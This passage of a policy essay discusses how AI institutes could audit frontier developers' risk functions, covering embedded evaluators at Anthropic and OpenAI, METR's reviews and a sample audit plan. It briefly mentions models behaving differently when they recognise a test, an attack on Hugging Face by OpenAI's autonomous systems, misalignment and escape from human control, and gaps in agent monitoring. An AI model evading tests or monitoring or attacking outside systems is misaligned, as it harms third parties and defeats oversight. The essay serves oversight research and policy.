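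Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The state laws were still in place at the end of November.

### Stricter proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a tougher federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to work inside the company, which some already do voluntarily. The government could block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

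The power to block training would go beyond anything in the four laws, and beyond Braithwaite's proposal, in which the agency approved a company's rules but not each product. Blocking training could prevent harm that a model might cause inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it. But officials would have to predict how dangerous a model will be before it exists, relying mostly on the developer's own forecasts. Experience with banks' risk models gives good reason to expect developers to underestimate the danger when a higher forecast would cost them money.

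David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), meaning that a regulator ends up serving the industry it regulates, often by keeping out new competitors. The concern is reasonable. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million. Large developers also have more lawyers to shape the detailed rules.

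But a law can benefit a company and still be a good law. The waiting period would probably hurt the developer with the strongest model most, so it would be an odd way for a leading company to protect itself. The charge is stronger against the fixed costs of assessment and testing, and legislators could answer it by exempting small developers. They could also give public-interest groups access to the rulemaking, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

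Where to set such an exemption depends on what the law regulates. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate the company rather than the model. They thought that thresholds based on training computation would become less useful over time, because developers can also improve a model by giving it more computation when it answers a question. Many risks also arise from how a company behaves, such as how it protects its models from theft and what it lets them do internally. They suggested applying the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development.

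Their argument applies especially well to regulating risk functions, because a risk function works on all of a company's models and a chief risk officer's independence doesn't change from one model to the next. The main objection is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger one's methods, and never reach the spending threshold. Direct testing of models would have to cover that case, since a company of 20 people is unlikely to have an independent risk function to audit.

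California already combines the two approaches, with one threshold for the computation used to train a model and another for the company's revenue. The revenue test leaves a gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would close. A new developer with several billion dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a model above the computation threshold without having to produce a framework, although it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

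## How an AI institute could audit a developer's risk function

The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology ministry, opened in 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal agency for measurement and standards, opened in 2024 under a different name. Both mostly test models directly, under voluntary agreements with developers. Their staff check, often before a model's release, whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and they try to get past its safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes and had given outside testers of its o3 model early versions as well as the final release candidates.

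In 2025 the American institute used such tests to find two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But such tests don't show why the developer's own staff missed the flaws, or whether they would miss the next ones.

Testers may also struggle to examine the right version of a model, or to examine it thoroughly enough. The British institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

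An institute could start auditing risk functions with the staff and agreements it already has. RAND suggested that workplace inspectors ask why an employer's safety programme had not prevented each hazard they found. Model testers could similarly ask why the developer's own evaluations had missed each serious fault they found, and include the answer in the test report. After a year or two, the institute would know where each developer's checks tend to fail.

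### What a full system audit would need

Someone auditing a risk function needs different access from someone testing a model. The most useful material would be drafts of safety assessments, messages between risk staff and managers, and the files on releases that somebody opposed. The auditor also needs to interview junior staff without their managers present. American bank examiners can do all this by law and can question a bank's officers under oath. The EU's AI Office can at least demand documents, but the British and American AI institutes generally see only what a developer agrees to show them.

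The institutes employ people who can tell whether an evaluation is technically sound. Fewer of their staff probably know how to get a nervous employee to explain how managers really made a decision. Former bank examiners, accident investigators and internal auditors have that skill, though they might not notice that a test was measuring the wrong ability. Pairing the two kinds of specialist is probably quicker than training either to do the other's job.

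A developer's training methods may be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and foreign spies would want them. The institute could require auditors to read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, on its equipment, and to leave with their findings but not the technical details. It could also bar auditors who have seen one developer's methods from joining a competitor for a year or two. Freedom-of-information law in both countries protects trade secrets, but an auditor's note that the head of safety lost an argument may not count as one. A statute should therefore specifically exempt audit files, as American law does for bank examinations.

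Without a statute, the institute would need the developer's consent to all this. It could ask for a fixed-term agreement, of two years for example, so that the developer could not lawfully end it soon after a critical finding. The agreement could also let the institute publish a list of what it had asked to see and what the developer had refused. Governments could make an audit a condition of large AI contracts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a developer that advertised its audits and then obstructed them, though a court might not agree that customers had been misled.

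An agreement can't give the institute power to fine a developer or force the developer to correct a fault. An agreement also can't fully protect employees who talk to auditors. California's law does protect risk staff who report a catastrophic danger to federal authorities, but it might not protect an employee who tells a private evaluator the same thing, which is one reason to prefer a government auditor.

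### Evaluators working inside the developers

The closest existing practice is embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR such access in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

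OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

The terms differ considerably. The table compares three of these arrangements with American bank examination.

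| Arrangement | Access | What the firm controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools similar to those of internal risk assessors | It can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them, but cannot veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and researchers | It can request redactions of confidential information and decides whether to confirm what employees say |
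| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | It approves Transluce's staff and any extra access, can request redactions, and can stop publication of results on internal-only models |
| Bank examiners | Whatever they need to examine the bank, by law | It cannot refuse access, but the public sees few of the findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation. That committee could also be useful to an institute, because the committee would hear about problems that managers had kept out of the published report.

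The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for auditing a risk function. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

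Under another of Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent Apollo from publishing a false rumour. But if a manager overruled a risk officer in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, the only evidence may be what attendees remember. If OpenAI declined to confirm their account, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

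Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. Like the examiners, the team has daily access, but it lacks their legal authority, since a bank can't remove its examiners. METR can, however, publish much more than a bank examiner can. An institute with statutory access and METR's freedom to publish would have both advantages.

Evaluators also differ in whether developers pay them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers supply access and computing. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest business user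 of Anthropic's coding tool. Like the auditors in Gujarat, an evaluator with that much at stake has a clear reason to avoid offending its client.

Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that no such source existed yet. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. An institute could collect a levy from all the large developers and assign the evaluators itself. Until a legislature authorised the levy, developers could voluntarily pay into a shared fund, provided they gave up any say in who received the money.

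### What METR's reviews found

METR was reviewing developers' safety claims before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded instead by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests.

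In October METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's work, the claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and described its report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

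This result shows why an auditor should assess the level of danger separately from the quality of the risk function. The danger was low largely because the models' capabilities were limited, which had little to do with the risk function. A risk function that has overseen such models with few incidents may still be unable to cope with more capable ones. Anthropic's models are becoming more capable quickly, so the weaknesses in its evidence matter more than the reassuring conclusion.

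The October review was fairly light. METR read the internal risk report but did not yet have employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In November, after getting deeper access, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such disagreements are valuable in a system audit because the threshold determines when the developer's stronger precautions begin.

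METR had deeper access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted, for readers, most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but nobody outside can check it. Even without a statute, an institute could help if Anthropic let two of the institute's staff read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions.

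In October 2026, METR also reported several gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), and OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most capable models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff are now better at finding such gaps themselves.

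Four competing developers have already admitted the same outside reviewer, which makes a common audit by an institute more plausible than it might have seemed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot that examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In June 2026, however, METR could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal team had approved the text, as METR (2026) disclosed.

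### Proposals for internal and external audit

Embedded assessors come from outside, but Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has argued that developers also need strong auditors of their own. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, he applied the three lines model to AI companies and argued that it could help them find gaps in their risk coverage. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he proposed a team, independent of senior management, that reports directly to the board. It would look for ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and be a contact point for whistleblowers.

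Schuett recognised that senior managers could capture an internal audit team, and that the team's value depends on whether its members can spot bad practices. Wells Fargo and Boeing also had people whose job was to object. But a good internal audit team at a developer would leave an institute with much less to do, because the institute could repeat a sample of the team's work and spend the rest of its time elsewhere. The institute could begin by asking how often the auditors had criticised something the chief executive wanted.

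*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposes that qualified outsiders verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards, using secure access to confidential information. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing. The paper describes four "assurance levels", which run from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

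The levels are useful because "audit" can mean many different things. A reader who knew that METR's October review drew only on the developer's own report would not expect it to have caught a deliberate deception. The danger is that developers will advertise a level as if it measured their safety, when a company could do badly in a very thorough audit.

### A one-year audit plan

Suppose an institute has a two-year agreement with one developer and wants to audit the developer's risk function in the first year. The times below are assumptions.

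| Months | What the auditors do | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Read the safety framework, list recent release decisions and agree on rules for planted faults | 60 |
| 3–6 | Examine 30 release decisions and trace every objection | 150 |
| 4–9 | Plant 20 known faults in the developer's evaluations | 100 |
| 7–9 | Interview 40 employees in private | 40 |
| 10–12 | Check corrections, hear the developer's reply and write the report | 90 |

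The total is 440 person-days, or two full-time auditors working 220 days each. Auditing five developers would take ten people, plus managers and security staff. This estimate may be low, since METR has six people at Anthropic alone, though they are also assessing the models.

Release decisions should include any decision to give a model to more people or let it do more without supervision, including inside the company. They should also include delays and cancellations, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, because these show when risk staff win. The auditors could choose 20 decisions at random and choose the other ten from those that probably caused an argument. If managers overruled an objection in one decision out of ten, the random sample would include at least one such case about 88% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. If they did so in only one decision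 out of 50, the random sample would miss it about two times in three, so the auditors also need the ten decisions chosen for likely disagreement.

For each objection, the auditors would find out who raised it, who answered, what changed and whether the board heard about it. Suppose the 30 decisions produced 24 objections, of which managers accepted ten, rejected eight with written reasons and never answered six. The auditors might disagree with some of the eight rejections, but the six unanswered objections are the clearer sign of a weak risk function, because nobody had to explain why the risk was worth taking.

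The auditors should also examine decisions that drew no objections. Staff may have agreed with the release, or they may have learned that objecting was pointless. The auditors could compare early and final drafts of the safety assessment to see whether somebody softened the warnings. In the interviews, they could ask each person about the last concern they decided not to raise.

The 20 planted faults would test whether staff check their own evaluations properly. A fault might be a result from an older model filed under the new one's name, a scoring error that counts missing answers as passes, or a test run with settings that make the model seem less capable than it is. The developer would tell staff that auditors might plant faults during the year, but not when. The head of internal audit would keep a sealed list of the faults and, before the results reached anyone deciding on a release,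 remove any that staff had missed.

If staff catch 16 of the 20, or 80%, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from roughly 56% to 94%. At a true rate of 56%, staff would catch 16 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and at 94% they would catch 16 or fewer about as rarely.

The institute could reasonably conclude that staff catch more than half of faults like these, but that their checks are not close to perfect. If staff normally caught 95%, they would miss four or more out of 20 less than 2% of the time. The institute would also have good reason to ask how each of the four faults got through and to plant similar ones the following year.

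Catching 16 of 20 planted faults would not justify a ranking. If the same staff had caught 13 of 20 the year before, their score would have risen by 15 percentage points, but the approximate 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 42. Another developer's score of 14 or 18 would be just as hard to distinguish from 16. The institute would need about 60 planted faults to measure an 80% rate to within ten points.

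The average could also hide the most important result. If the auditors planted five faults in each of four kinds of evaluation, staff could score 80% by catching all 15 faults in three kinds but only one of the five in the tests for biological weapons. Nor can a score on planted faults show how well staff would notice a danger that neither they nor the auditors had imagined. The institute should therefore never interpret a score of 80% as "80% safe" or use the score to approve a release.

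### Capture, expertise and the missing accident record

Some critics think the auditors would soon effectively be working for the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

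His point about authority is right, and a statute would resolve it. His point about closeness applies to governments too, because an institute hires from the same small group of specialists, and many of its staff could later earn far more at a developer. Because there are only a handful of developers to audit, offending one could also damage an auditor's career. The institute could move auditors to a different developer every two or three years, but then more people would know each developer's secrets. It might be better for the British and American institutes to repeat part of each other's audits. If a second team re-examined five of the 30 decisions and found unanswered objections that the first team had left out, the first team's managers would have a strong reason to replace it.

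Another difficulty is that most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess, according to EconoTimes. She added that testing the model alone may miss the effect of the software around it.

METR's review of Anthropic's February report suggests how much of an audit needs specialist knowledge. METR needed only careful reading to notice that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But it also drew on its own research into how badly people answer such surveys, which an ordinary auditor would not have known about. An institute can therefore let experienced auditors do much of the work of tracing decisions, but it needs specialists to design the planted faults and judge whether an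 evaluation measures the right thing. If it can't recruit enough specialists, it should audit fewer developers properly before expanding.

A bank supervisor can compare a bank's forecast with 250 days of trading results, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to compare with a developer's forecast. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about audits before the science can support them. She points out that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

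She is right that an auditor can't yet certify that a developer's risk is below some number, but the auditor can check whether the developer follows its own methods and corrects mistakes. Some claims are also becoming specific enough to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about unintended behaviour, including one that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of unintended behaviour is likely to be mitigated. The report also describes how Anthropic evaluates its internal monitoring, and an auditor could examine the claim about catastrophic harm by repeating some of those evaluations.

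Near misses provide more evidence. NPR reports that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems alarmed researchers in 2026. An auditor could investigate that incident as an inspector would investigate an injury, and ask which of OpenAI's controls should have stopped it. Even a thorough investigation would not show how likely a much larger disaster is, so the institute's report should give an opinion on the risk function and keep it separate from any estimate of the danger.

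An audit could do harm if politicians and customers took it as proof of safety, especially if the auditor had seen little evidence, or had seen evidence that the public could not. Cotra's preferred remedy is to publish more of the evidence about risk so that other researchers can challenge the auditor's reasoning. Where publication would expose real secrets, the institute can at least read the full version and judge the developer's redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR read the unredacted report and assessed Anthropic's redactions.

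The audit report should list what the auditors asked for and did not get, which faults staff missed, and which objections managers left unanswered. It should not give a single grade, because a company can advertise "four stars" more easily than "six safety objections received no reply". Some readers will still find the existence of an audit reassuring, which is a good reason not to let a developer use the audit as a defence in court.

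### Whether to keep testing models directly

An institute that began auditing risk functions would have to decide how much direct testing to keep. One reason to test less is that system audits may find dangers that tests of a finished model can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result can be misleading.

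Direct testing also uses scarce specialists, and it can crowd out the developer's own work if both look for the same faults.

But an institute that stopped testing models would have little way of knowing whether its audits were any good. Suppose an audit concludes that a developer's staff carefully check their evaluations of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the institute then tests the same model and quickly finds a serious ability that the staff had missed, either the audit was too generous or the evaluations didn't test for the right things. Planted faults can't reveal the second problem, because staff might catch all 20 errors in a set of tests that leaves out the most dangerous ability.

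Government officials who work on nuclear weapons or national cyber defence can also test for abilities that a company's staff may not be allowed to know about. Giving up those tests would be wasteful, and they are less likely to crowd out the developer's own work because the developer could not run them itself.

On balance, the institute should keep a smaller testing programme and choose tests that add to the audit. It could test every major model for dangers that depend on classified knowledge, and pick a few other models at random for broader testing. The testers should record their results before they see the auditors' conclusions, so that neither team adjusts its findings to match the other's. If the two teams keep disagreeing about the same developer, the institute should test that developer's models more often until it finds out why.
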